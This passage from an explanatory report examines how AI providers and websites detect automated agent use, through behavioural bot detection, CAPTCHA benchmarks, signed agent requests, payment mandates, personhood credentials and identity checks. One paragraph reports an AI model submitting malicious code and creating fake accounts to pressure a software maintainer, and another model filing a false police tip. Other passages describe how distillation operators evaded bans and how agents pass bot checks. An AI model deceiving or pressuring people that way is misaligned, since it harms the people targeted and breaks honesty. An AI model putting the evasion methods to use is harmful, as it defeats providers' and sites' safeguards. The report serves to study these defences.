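| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 |
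| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 |

Alibaba's accounts averaged one exchange every 100 seconds for a whole day, which is too many for a person but ordinary for a coding agent. They had more than 151 million exchanges in total across May, June and July. The average Moonshot account had fewer exchanges than the accounts of many people who chat with Claude at work, so a limit on requests per account would have missed it.

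The Moonshot requests also came from people and businesses who thought they were using Kimi, Moonshot's own model. Moonshot passed their requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers. Some of those customers were presumably typing their own requests, so a network of fraudulent accounts carried some human-driven use. A provider can use links between accounts to tell that one organisation controls them, but not whether a person decided on each request.

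Sometimes a provider can't even tell from its traffic which organisation is the customer. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Some of the accounts that Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's attributions because the traffic data is private, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But OpenAI has made a similar accusation. According to Just Security, it told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest its models' output. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory on the practice. The advisory names six companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US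 AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026).

On the other side, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, one of the companies Anthropic later accused. He attributes the accusations to "technological hegemony anxiety" and points out that distillation is common across the industry. He questions Anthropic's motive and whether copying is wrong, but does not address the account counts or the timing. Alibaba had not responded to the newspaper's request for comment.

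Detection didn't keep the operators out for long. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the accounts behind a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude, but the operator was back within days. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention. Under that arrangement the provider doesn't store the content of requests, so investigators can't search it for repeated templates.

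## What a website can tell from behaviour and human tests

A website operator can learn more about its visitors than a provider can about its API customers, because web pages run in the visitor's browser and can record typing, scrolling and mouse movement. But the first request reaches the site before the visitor has done anything on the page, so bot detection starts with the network address and the connection, and adds behaviour as the visit goes on.

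### Addresses, connections and browsers

A network address shows roughly where a request comes from, such as a home broadband line or a data centre. Each request also carries a user agent, a line of text in which the browser or program names itself. These two signals catch software that runs on rented servers under its own name, but they miss many of the AI agents that now browse the web. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, give two reasons. Many agents drive an ordinary browser, so they carry its ordinary user agent. Some, such as Claude for Chrome, also run on the user's own computer, so their requests come from the user's home address. (An agent can identify itself by signing its requests, but signing is voluntary.)

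When software opens a secure connection, it sends the server a list of the encryption methods it supports, in order of preference. Browsers and programming libraries send different lists, so a server can often recognise the software even when it gives a false name. Servers can compare headers, the descriptive lines at the top of every request, in the same way.

Websites can detect older kinds of bot very well. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst sent three conventional crawlers, programs that follow links and fetch pages in bulk, to a test website 30 times each. Connection evidence alone identified every crawler session.

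It worked much less well on the six AI agents in the same study. Most of them control a version of Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on, so their connections look like Chrome's to the server. The clearest difference was the order of their encryption preferences, which probably depended on the computer's processor rather than on the agent. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT had almost the same fingerprint.

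The study rates its classifier with an F1 score, which is 2PR/(P + R). For Gemini, P (precision) is the share of sessions labelled Gemini that were Gemini, and R (recall) is the share of Gemini sessions that received the label. A perfect classifier scores 1. Using connection evidence alone, the classifier scored 0 for Gemini and 0.97 for people. But all 30 participants used the researchers' laptop, to keep their own network addresses out of the logs, so the classifier may just have learned to recognise the laptop.

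Once a page loads, a script on it can read the screen size, fonts, time zone, number of processor cores and similar details. These form a browser fingerprint, which describes a machine, and a person and an agent can share a machine. On one Mac, Wang and colleagues recorded identical fingerprints from OpenAI's Atlas browser, Claude for Chrome and Browser Use, an open-source agent. No person in their study shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the researchers warn against reading much into this, because the participants worked on their own computers. If a participant had asked Claude for Chrome to book a flight on her laptop, the site would presumably have recorded the same fingerprint as when she booked it herself.

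### Typing, scrolling and the mouse

Wang and colleagues built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping, and posting in a forum. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, performed 1,000 trials each. Fifty-six undergraduates supplied another 546 sessions.

The agents' pointers jumped from one click to the next, while the students' pointers left a continuous trail. The agents also scrolled in jumps. Three of them pasted text into fields, and those that pressed keys left gaps of a hundredth of a second or less between keystrokes. The students typed more slowly and much less evenly, and they often pressed the next key before releasing the last one.

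The researchers trained a classifier, also called FP-Agent, on four-fifths of the sessions and tested it on the rest. It had to identify each session as the work of a person or one of the seven agents. Its average F1 was 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone and 0.999 with behaviour alone, and it made no errors when it used both.

They then tried the free version of Cloudflare, a service that filters traffic for websites. They switched on both of its controls for blocking AI bots and sent the agents back to the site. Six agents completed their tasks, and only Manus, an agent from Meta, failed to get through. Manus identifies itself and appears in Cloudflare's public directory of bots, so Cloudflare probably blocked it by name.

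FP-Agent detected all seven agents, but the comparison with Cloudflare's free product favours it. FP-Agent had trained on hundreds of sessions in which the same agents did the same tasks on the same site, whereas Cloudflare has to work on all kinds of sites without turning away their customers. Cloudflare's paid products may also do better than the free one.

FP-Agent also did much worse on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, its average score using behaviour alone fell to 0.80 for the forum, 0.74 for shopping and 0.63 for booking flights. These scores count mistaking one agent for another as an error, so the classifier may have separated agents from people better than they suggest. Adding browser fingerprints brought the scores back above 0.93. But the agents ran on the same few systems in every task, and the students presumably used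 their own laptops throughout, so the classifier could recognise machines from its training data.

Detecting agents from behaviour also takes time. The behavioural classifier kept improving for about three minutes, and most of the agents had finished a task by then. A shop that relied on behaviour alone would often get a firm answer only around the time the agent placed its order. With browser fingerprints added, the classifier levelled off after about one minute.

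The Massachusetts researchers found a clearer case of the same problem. Each of their six agents made 30 runs through seven pages, and 30 people went through the same pages. Some of the pages test how a visitor perceives the page. On one, a button appears only when the pointer passes over a panel, and only two of the agents, AutoGen and Browser Use, clicked it. On another, the answer buttons in a quiz have hidden labels that contradict the visible text.

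With behavioural evidence, the classifier identified every agent and every person correctly. Thirty people are too few to show how often it would mistake other people for agents, and the perfect score may be partly due to the study's design. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern, another open-source agent, skipped the last page in all 30 runs, and the behavioural evidence included a record of which pages each visitor had reached. The classifier could therefore have used that record alone, rather than typing or movement, to tell these four agents from people who had finished the course.

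After only three requests, the F1 score with all the evidence combined was just over 0.60. That is much better than guessing among so many kinds of visitor, but far too low to justify blocking anyone. A publisher that wants to keep agents from reading an article has to decide before sending it, when it has seen almost no behaviour. The researchers suggest putting a harmless page in front of the protected one, which would give the site more time to decide but require an extra click from every reader.

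### Where the signal comes from

Both classifiers had trained on the agents they went on to identify. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) tested classifiers without such training. The team, mostly at the Technical University of Munich, trained four classifiers to tell human sessions from bot sessions. The human sessions came from a public collection of mouse recordings, and the researchers generated the bots' behaviour from statistical distributions. They then tested the classifiers on 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a widely used program for controlling browsers.

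A simple neural network labelled 39.1 percent of the Claude sessions as human, and a transformer, a more elaborate kind of network, labelled 34.5 percent as human. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, did so for 30.0 percent. The fourth classifier, XGBoost, also combines decision trees and labelled none of the sessions as human. The researchers consider its success brittle because it relied on features that happened to be missing from the agents' sessions.

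They then added a third class, "agent", to the training data. Across three kinds of model and ten random divisions of the data, the new classifiers detected every agent session. The researchers attribute the earlier failures to the labels, since a classifier with two labels has to put an agent in one of them. But the new classifiers, unlike the old ones, were also trained on examples of agents. The researchers acknowledge in a footnote that a two-label classifier would also catch agents if its training data counted them as bots. So the improvement probably came from the examples. The third label also lets a site treat a shopping agent differently from a scraper. An agent unlike any in the training data could still be misclassified.

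Choudhary and colleagues' classifier recognised agents by the mouse events that Playwright generates, which lack the steady stream of small movement and wheel events that a physical mouse produces. The researchers had expected to recognise agents by their rhythm, with a pause while the model reads the page and then a burst of actions, but the classifier still caught every agent after they removed all four features designed to capture this. It also caught every session when they made the agent's movements more human-like, at four levels of realism, because the agent was still working through Playwright.

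Wang and colleagues saw something similar in Skyvern. They measured a gap of about ten milliseconds between its keystrokes, then found the same figure as a setting in its published code. Much of what looks like an agent's own way of behaving is a programmer's choice, and an update can change it even if nobody is trying to avoid detection.

Choudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would probably miss agents that control a browser by other means, since they tested only one model and one automation program. Their human sessions came from people solving CAPTCHAs, who did no typing or scrolling. This might have made the agents easy to spot, but the detector still caught 100 percent of them after the team removed every feature that depended on the task.

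The agents in these three studies were mostly off-the-shelf products that did not try to avoid detection. *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* (Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that passed all the connection and session checks in its tests, although the timing of their actions still differed from people's.

Even a perfect detector of this kind could show only that software delivered the clicks, not whether a person decided on them. If a shopper approves every step her agent takes, the use is human-driven, but the pointer still jumps from button to button. Someone who copies an agent's messages into a form by hand without reading them would look like any other person typing. A site that wants no software clicking on its pages can use this signal directly, but the signal is only indirect evidence for a rule about automated use.

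### CAPTCHAs

A site can also test visitors with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that should be easy for people and hard for machines. Sites may put one in front of a search, login, sign-up or checkout when the traffic looks automated. Early CAPTCHAs asked people to copy out distorted text. Later ones ask them to pick out images, drag a piece into place or click icons in a certain order, and some also examine how the person moves while doing it.

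*HLL* ("Humanity's Last Line of Verification"; Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of puzzle in a simulated browser. On a clean page, where only the answer counted, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90 percent and the other seven ranged from 9 to 74 percent. Four models solved every distorted-text puzzle. Clicking icons in the right order was much harder, and even Opus 4.6 succeeded only 55.5 percent of the time.

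The researchers then made the test more realistic in three ways. They surrounded the puzzle with distracting content, made some types harder, and, for eight types, accepted a correct answer only if the recorded clicks and drags fitted the intended way of solving the puzzle. These are the average success rates for the five strongest models, in percent:

| Model | Clean page | Distracting page | Harder versions (five types) | Process also checked (eight types) |
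|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0 | 79.2 | 62.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8 | 65.8 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0 | 70.4 | 37.0 | 26.3 |
| Grok-4 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 9.0 | 11.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35.4 | 26.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

Checking how the puzzles were solved lowered Opus 4.6's pass rate the most. On the eight puzzle types with this check, it gave the right answer 88 percent of the time, but only 23.8 percent of its attempts passed. By this measure, how a visitor solves a puzzle was better evidence of automation than whether the visitor can solve it.

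That advantage shrank within months. In October 2026, Song, Peng and colleagues (*Correct Answers, Closed Gates*) ran newer models on nine of the same puzzle types with the process check switched on. In the same general-purpose harness, GPT-5.4 passed 11.1 percent and GPT-5.5 passed 66.7 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 38.9 percent and Opus 4.8 passed 61.1 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so these figures probably understate what agents can do now.

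The process check still rejected some correct answers. In the general-purpose harness, GPT-5.5 failed 30 of its 90 puzzles, 13 of them despite finding the right answer. Results also depended heavily on the harness. GPT-5.5 passed 26.7 percent of the puzzles in the weakest harness and 80.0 percent in one the researchers designed for the purpose. A CAPTCHA score therefore describes a model and its harness together, and a site can't know which harness a visitor will use.

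Success on one set of puzzles is also a poor guide to success on another. In the *UI-Venus-2 Technical Report* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 90 percent on HLL's clean pages, scored between 2.8 and 25.9 percent on five other CAPTCHA benchmarks. In *DarKnight* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 5 solved fewer than half of a set of puzzles from the dark web, the part of the internet reachable only through anonymising software. In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) relays an episode from a security report that Anthropic published in September. One of the company's most restricted models, which had to find the shape that didn't match the others, went over the same images repeatedly until the puzzle expired.

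People solve these puzzles more often than AI models do, though not every time. In *CaptchaArena*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same 4,000 puzzles, of 20 types. Two annotators solved 94.1 percent, while GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 solved between 49.4 and 69.2 percent. Ordinary visitors would probably do worse than the annotators, because they are in a hurry and may have poor eyesight or a small screen, so a site has to allow more than one attempt. Extra attempts also help machines. A small open model solved 11.4 percent before the researchers trained it on puzzles of these types. Afterwards, it solved 70.5 percent at the first attempt and 86.0 percent within five.

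Speed is another possible signal, since agents are still slow. In the October tests, GPT-5.5 took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle in its best harness and 167 seconds in the general-purpose one, including failed attempts. A site could set a shorter time limit, but that would also shut out some slow people. Delay also does little to deter an operator who can run hundreds of agents at once.

Better CAPTCHAs don't stop paid solvers, people who solve the puzzles for a fee so that someone else's software can continue. The test correctly detects a person, but that person may know nothing about the session and has no control over what happens afterwards.

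### What carries over to an AI provider

A provider's chat app usually runs in a browser, so the provider could collect typing and mouse evidence and use it to enforce a ban on scripts. It could also show a CAPTCHA to an account that sends messages around the clock. Neither works on the API, which has no page to type, scroll or click on, so the provider loses the behavioural evidence, which was by far the strongest kind in the studies.

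Without behavioural data, the classifier in *Whose Agent Are You?* identified visitors with 85.7 percent accuracy from the timing of their requests, 82.0 percent from their headers and 76.7 percent from their connections. Timing identified people less well than any other class, with an F1 of 0.54. It also needed a whole visit to work, and its average score after the first few requests was only about 0.30. These results come from visits to a website and may not transfer closely to requests to a model, which have a different rhythm.

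Connections and headers identify the software that sent a request, and on an API the sender is always software. Suppose a hospital's server passes on questions that clinicians type during the day and runs a batch job over patient records at night. Both sets of requests would arrive over the same kind of connection, with the same headers.

This evidence is more useful for checking whether a program is what it claims to be. Earlier researchers found many bots that claimed to be browsers but opened connections the way simple programming libraries do. A provider could detect a script posing as its official app in the same way. That would help Anthropic enforce its ban on resale services that misrepresent the client, although a genuine app can still run unattended.

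The deployer can record what happens on the page, such as how long a user took to type a question, and could pass this on to the provider. But the provider would have to trust these records. A deployer that wanted to present a batch job as human-driven use could send invented typing times with every request.

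## Signed proof of who or what is acting

A deployer could sign its records of typing times before sending them to the provider. The signature would show that the records came from the deployer and that nobody had altered them on the way. But a deployer could also sign times it had invented. Every attestation, meaning a cryptographically signed statement about a device, program, agent or approval, has this limit.

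A signer has two matching keys, one private and one public. The private key produces a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits that exact message. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the private key signed the message. Whether the message is true depends on the signer's honesty and on what the signer could know.

Suppose a woman asks an agent to find her a flight to Lisbon for under €400 and approves the task once. The agent runs for eight hours without her, comparing fares, filling in forms and paying. A person gave the instruction, but the use is automated. If a signature looks the same in this case as when she approves every click, a rule about automated use can't rely on it.

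### Agents that sign their web requests

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets automated visitors sign their requests to websites. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is developing it. The group's September 2026 draft, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), is by employees of Cloudflare and Google. The group can still change or replace the draft.

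The agent's operator publishes its public keys at a web address it controls. Each request from the agent carries a signature, a list of what the signature covers, its creation and expiry times, and the address of the keys. The website fetches the keys, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. If the check succeeds, the site can allow, limit or block that operator's address, much as it does with network addresses today.

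The signature must cover at least the name of the website, the address of the keys, and the signature's creation and expiry times. A signature that covers only these is valid for any page or form on the site until it expires, so anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours and encourage operators to cover more of the request.

A valid signature proves only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. They leave authenticating human users, and how those users delegate tasks, outside the protocol. Under their definition, the "user" who directs an agent may be another system. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) adds that an ordinary script can use an agent's valid identity,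 so the signature doesn't show that a language model is involved.

Several large companies have started signing their agents' requests. When Cloudflare introduced a category for signed agents in August 2025, its first members were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser (Lee, *The age of agents*). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains how sites can recognise signed requests from ChatGPT's cloud browser, and lists Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel as services that check them automatically. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some of its agent's requests are signed and that sites should keep using their older checks. Meta began signing requests from its Muse agent around October 12, 2026, without an announcement, but few of the agent's requests are signed so far (Rijo, 2026, *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed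 ID in a quiet test*).

Most of these signatures identify a service with many customers. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* distinguishes "direct" bots, which only one operator can run, from "intermediary" agents, which many different people can direct. A site may trust the company behind an intermediary without trusting everyone who uses it. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) notes that the website can identify the intermediary but not the person behind it. One remedy is a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that stands for one customer of the agent service. It lets a site act against a single account without blocking the whole service, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*. A new coalition is taking agent identity to the IETF.

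If the woman's agent signs its requests, every airline it visits between nine and five receives valid signatures. The airlines learn which company's software is visiting, and a hashed user ID could show them that all the visits are for one customer. But they would receive the same signatures if she were watching the screen and approving each click, so Web Bot Auth can support a rule about agents but not one about automated use.

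It can't identify human visitors either, because people's browsers don't sign requests and neither do most bots. Meunier and Major write that a site can't infer anything about the sender from a missing signature, including whether the sender is human, automated or trying to hide. An agent that does sign can abandon its address and start again under another. The protocol doesn't try to prevent this, since it is meant for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, warns that some agents will work inside the customer's own browser or app and may be indistinguishable from the customer.

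If sites treat signed agents worse than unsigned visitors, operators have a reason not to sign. Rules that depend on signing are more likely to work if they reward it, for example by letting signed agents make more requests or see pages that sites block unknown bots from visiting.

Some agents have also deceived people about who they were. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with live internet access. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute says no harm resulted. In its own assessment, Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". The cyber safeguards were off during the test, so the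 result is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use. Fortune reported that, also in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, where officers would expect tips to come from the public.

These cases are a good reason not to rely on a model's own statement that it is an AI. A signature that the provider's browser adds automatically is more dependable, because the model doesn't control whether it is included. But the signature covers only what the agent does through that browser.

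### Official apps and trusted devices

A website may also want proof that a visitor is using an official app or an ordinary browser, rather than a script posing as one. Many phones and laptops contain hardware, controlled by the manufacturer rather than the owner, that can provide such evidence by signing a statement about the software the device is running.

In May 2023 Google engineers proposed bringing such statements to the web through Web Environment Integrity (WEI). A web page would request a token from the browser, which would pass the request to an attester such as Google Play. The attester would sign a statement containing its name and its verdict on whether the device was trustworthy, and the website would check the statement. The engineers also considered including the name of the browser and a way to limit how many tokens one device could obtain. They wanted advertisers to know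 that people had seen their ads, and social networks to know that popular posts were popular with real people.

*The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web*, a post on Eric Rescorla's blog Educated Guesswork, argues that the basic version would have proved very little. If the person trying to deceive the site controls the browser, a token shows only that they could afford one approved device. They could use that device to get tokens for a great many visits, whatever software made the visits. Limiting the number of tokens would force a fraudster to buy more devices, but a strict limit would also block honest people who browse a lot.

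To know how a visitor's software behaved, a site would need a statement covering the browser, its extensions and probably the operating system. It could then turn away anyone who used Linux, a small browser or an ad blocker. Google promised in its WEI proposal that people could keep using extensions and modified browsers. Rescorla doubted this, because a site that accepts any modification learns nothing useful from the token. Making WEI prove more would therefore have left people less freedom to choose their own software.

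Mozilla, Brave and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also criticised the proposal. Ben Wiser, one of the Google engineers, told an objector in *Intent to Prototype* (Wiser, 2023) that he shared the concern about giving site owners power over users, and that browsing without attestation was meant to remain possible. But any site could still have required the token for entry. In *What’s happening with Google’s new “dangerous” Web-Environment-Integrity specification* (2023), the rival browser maker Vivaldi called for legislation and a smaller market share for Google. In November 2023 Google dropped WEI, citing the feedback, and turned to a narrower experiment with web content shown inside Android apps.

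WEI would not have helped with the Lisbon flight. If the agent runs in the woman's usual browser on her own laptop, the device and browser are genuine whether she is sitting there or at work, so the tokens would be valid either way.

Google has since introduced a challenge that instead asks visitors to scan a QR code with a phone to prove that a person is present (Zhen, 2026, *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*). Google wants this to make automated fraud too expensive to be worthwhile. The challenge has been in preview since July 24, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Fraud Defense release notes*.

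Critics have raised some of the same objections to the new check as to WEI. On Android it requires Google Play services, which versions of Android without Google's software normally lack, according to heise online's *Google's new reCAPTCHA*. The developers of GrapheneOS, one such version, have linked the check to WEI and warn that Apple and Google are gaining control over which devices can reach large parts of the internet, according to CyberInsider. Google offers picture and audio puzzles to people who can't use the phone check. These make the check much fairer but weaken it as proof of a person, since AI models can now solve many such puzzles.

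If an airline showed the QR code only at the start, the woman could scan it and leave, and the agent would carry on. Showing it again at checkout would make the agent wait for her. Even then, a scan would show only that someone with a suitable phone was available at that moment, not that the woman had looked at the fare.

Cloudflare is developing a possible broader successor, a protocol called PACT, to verify legitimate visits by both people and AI agents (Collins, 2026, *Keeping the internet authentic*). Google, Shopify and browser makers back it, according to Montti (2026, *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*). WEI came from Google alone and never had that kind of support.

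An AI provider could also ask for proof that a request comes from its official client, for instance to keep subscribers from using outside harnesses for commercial reasons. That would not work on the API, where customers write their own software.

### Signed approval of a purchase

A signature can also cover a decision, such as a person's approval of a purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how an agent can prove that approval to a shop and a payment company. It uses signed approvals called mandates. One goes to the shop and covers what the agent may buy, and another goes to the companies that handle the payment. Google launched AP2 with the support of more than 60 firms, including Mastercard, American Express and PayPal, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*.

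AP2 has two modes. In "human present" mode, the airline signs the final checkout, which lists the flight and price, and sends it to the agent. The agent prepares the mandates and passes them to a "trusted surface", a screen that must run on ordinary code with no language model. The woman sees the checkout there and signs. A cryptographic fingerprint of the checkout ties her signature to it, so the agent can't swap in a different flight afterwards.

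In "human not present" mode, she approves a set of limits instead, such as the destination, the dates and the €400. The signed limits include the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable flight, it signs the checkout with its own key and sends it to the airline with the signed limits. The airline must check that the purchase meets every limit that applies to it. The limits should also expire as soon as the task allows. After presenting them for one purchase, the agent must not use them for another unless the first is rejected. That last rule needs to be enforced, because AP2 treats the agent as a possible attacker, which might ignore it.

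For the Lisbon flight, the mandates would show that the woman approved the limits and that the agent chose and bought the flight itself. If she had set the limits to expire at noon, the airline should refuse a purchase at two. An airline or bank could also accept unattended purchases up to a certain price and require her to be present for more expensive ones. Of the signatures considered so far, only these mandates can support a rule that treats automated use differently.

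A mandate works because a shop that follows AP2 must receive one before it completes an agent's purchase. An agent without a mandate can't buy anything there, whereas an agent that doesn't sign its web requests looks like most other visitors. But an agent may be able to use an ordinary checkout page in the customer's browser, where the shop doesn't ask for a mandate.

AP2 also allows the company behind the agent to sign with its own key instead of the user's, which AP2's *Flow Examples* describes as the "trusted agent provider" model. The airline then has only the provider's word that the woman approved anything. That may be enough for a €400 flight and a provider with a reputation to lose, but it is weaker evidence than her own signature.

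A signature also does not show that she read what she signed. Loosemore recommends measures that protect customers whether or not an agent identifies itself, including spending caps, a new confirmation request before unusual or irreversible actions, receipts, and a way to undo mistakes.

According to AP2, its standardisation is continuing in two working groups of the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets standards for secure login. The unofficial site agentpaymentsprotocol.eu reports that the card networks Mastercard and Visa chair the payments group, which is also drawing on Mastercard's own scheme, Verifiable Intent.

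The same design could work for other decisions. A hospital's software could require a doctor to sign a specific prescription before an agent sends it, and keep the signature for inspectors. The signature would be better evidence than a log entry that someone clicked "approve", because it would tie a particular person to a particular action. The hospital would still have to make sure the doctor had time to read the prescription.

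### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential is a digital token showing that its holder is a real, distinct person, without revealing which one. *Personhood credentials* (Adler et al., 2024) proposed that people use such tokens to prove online that they are real.

An issuer, such as a government or a private organisation, first checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have one of its credentials. It then signs a credential, which the person keeps on a phone or other device. When a website asks for proof, the device shows that it holds a valid credential without revealing which one. The website checks the proof with the issuer's public key.

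A website can limit each person to one account by having the person's device combine a secret in the credential with the site's name to produce a code. A person always gets the same code on a given site, so the site can detect a second account. The code is different on every site, so two sites can't use it to tell that they share a customer. The limit applies to each issuer separately, so one person might be able to open five accounts on a site that accepts credentials from five issuers.

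The hardest part is checking that an applicant hasn't enrolled before. World ID, the best-known system, uses a device called the Orb to photograph people's irises and compares the result with earlier enrolments, so it requires special equipment and people willing to have their eyes scanned. Proof of Humanity asks applicants for a video and has existing members vouch for them, so it depends on the members' honesty.

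Adler and colleagues also see a use for the credentials with AI agents. An agent could show that it acts for a real person, and a site could suspend that person's access if the agent misbehaved, without learning who they were. Credentials could also reveal that one person was behind several agents that appeared to be independent. The credentials would provide a useful form of accountability, because a person could lose access for what their agent does. But Adler and colleagues go too far in suggesting that they would signal credible supervision. The woman's credential would be valid all day while she was at work and nobody was supervising the agent.

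They add that people might come to suspect agents without credentials of having something to hide. Meunier and Major take the opposite view of a missing signature. Which view is right depends on how many people use the system. If nearly every honest person had a credential, not having one would be some reason for suspicion. While few do, a site that treated everyone without one as suspect would mostly suspect honest people.

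Selling or lending a credential is a more serious problem than theft, because a theft victim has a reason to report it and someone who rented theirs out does not. Cryptography can't distinguish a thief or a renter from an honest user, because the credential is genuine. An issuer could require frequent renewal, or a phone could check the holder's face at each use. These measures would make lending less convenient, but a lender who is paid enough can still complete the check, as paid solvers do for CAPTCHAs.

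The limit per person still makes operating on a large scale more expensive. If each of the roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts in the three Chinese companies' distillation campaigns had needed its own credential, the companies would have had to find about as many people to lend theirs. At a hypothetical $50 each, that would cost $1.2 million, which a large AI company could afford but most spammers could not.

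Bans would also last longer, because people whose accounts were closed would still have the same codes and could not open new ones. Alibaba would have had to recruit thousands of other people to replace the accounts that Anthropic banned. None of this would affect a person who runs one agent around the clock on their own credential. A provider could ban someone it caught lending a credential, but it would not know who they were or who had paid them.

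## Identity checks on account holders

An identity check reveals the account holder's name, which a personhood credential does not. Banks have run these checks, called "know your customer" (KYC), for decades, and AI companies have begun to copy parts of the process.

### How banks check customers

A new customer at a US bank gives a name, date of birth, address and identification number. The bank verifies these details, usually against a passport or driving licence and sometimes against a credit agency's records. If the customer is a company, the bank also has to find out which people own or control it, because a criminal can hide behind a chain of companies.

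The bank then rates the customer's risk. A retired teacher who expects a monthly pension gets few questions. A newly formed import business with owners in three countries and large cash takings gets many more, and the bank reviews its account more often.

The bank monitors the account for as long as it stays open. If the teacher starts receiving forty payments a week from strangers and sends the money abroad the same day, the bank's software should flag the account for an employee to examine. A bank that suspects a crime must report it to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, and must not tip off the customer. An AI provider that copied only the passport check would miss this case, because the teacher's passport is genuine.

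Know-your-customer (KYC) checks identify someone the bank can hold responsible for an account. They don't show who is using the account at a given moment, or whether a person is using it at all. A customer may pay her rent by standing order, lend her card to her daughter, or let a budgeting app move her savings. Similarly, a developer can show an AI provider his passport and then leave an agent running on the account for days.

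### Checks on ordinary AI accounts

OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a help page from October 2026, describes two checks that the company may require before a customer can use certain models, features or programmes. For business verification, OpenAI asks for the organisation's legal name, address and official documents, which it may compare with tax or company registers. For identity verification, a person photographs an original government ID and, if OpenAI asks, takes a selfie. OpenAI does not accept photocopies, screenshots or digital driving licences.

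OpenAI lets each person verify only one account or organisation. When it introduced the check in April 2025, an ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, as Singh reported in the newspaper Business Standard. Under the current rule, an ID does not become usable again after a set period. The rule therefore limits each person much as a personhood credential would, except that OpenAI also learns who the person is.

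A customer who fails the check keeps their existing access, so the check only controls access to the restricted features. OpenAI sometimes demands ID outside these programmes. Its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* explains that the company needs to make sure users are eligible for its services and that it makes no exceptions. Neither page specifies what triggers a request or how long OpenAI keeps the images.

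Anthropic's checks on consumers are based on a privacy policy that took effect on July 8, 2026. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* states that the company may ask people to confirm their age or identity, and that the changes cover only consumer accounts, not business plans or the developer platform. According to CyberInsider, Anthropic may collect images of an ID, the details printed on it, photographs or videos of the user, a template of the user's facial geometry, and the result of the check.

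Anthropic has described the triggers for ID checks in different ways. In April 2026 a spokesperson said that the company asks for ID in a small number of cases where it sees signs of fraud or abuse (Business Today, 2026). In June another spokesperson, Michael Aciman, said that the new policy was for a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and that it gave them a way to appeal (SC Media, *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users*, 2026). But Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also mentions "routine platform integrity checks" and access to certain capabilities. That wording would allow the company to ask many more people for ID than either spokesperson suggested.

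Persona, an identity-checking company, collects and holds the IDs and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them and can view the records when needed, such as to review an appeal, but it doesn't copy the images to its own systems. Anthropic says it won't train models on them and will share them outside this arrangement only when the law requires it.

Checking flagged accounts first is more like how a bank monitors existing accounts than how it opens new ones. Most users never have to show a passport, and someone Anthropic wrongly suspects gets a chance to correct the mistake. But the check comes too late to deter anyone, and an abuser whose traffic looks ordinary never faces it. The July policy changes nothing for most automated use, which goes through the API.

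### Verified access for security work

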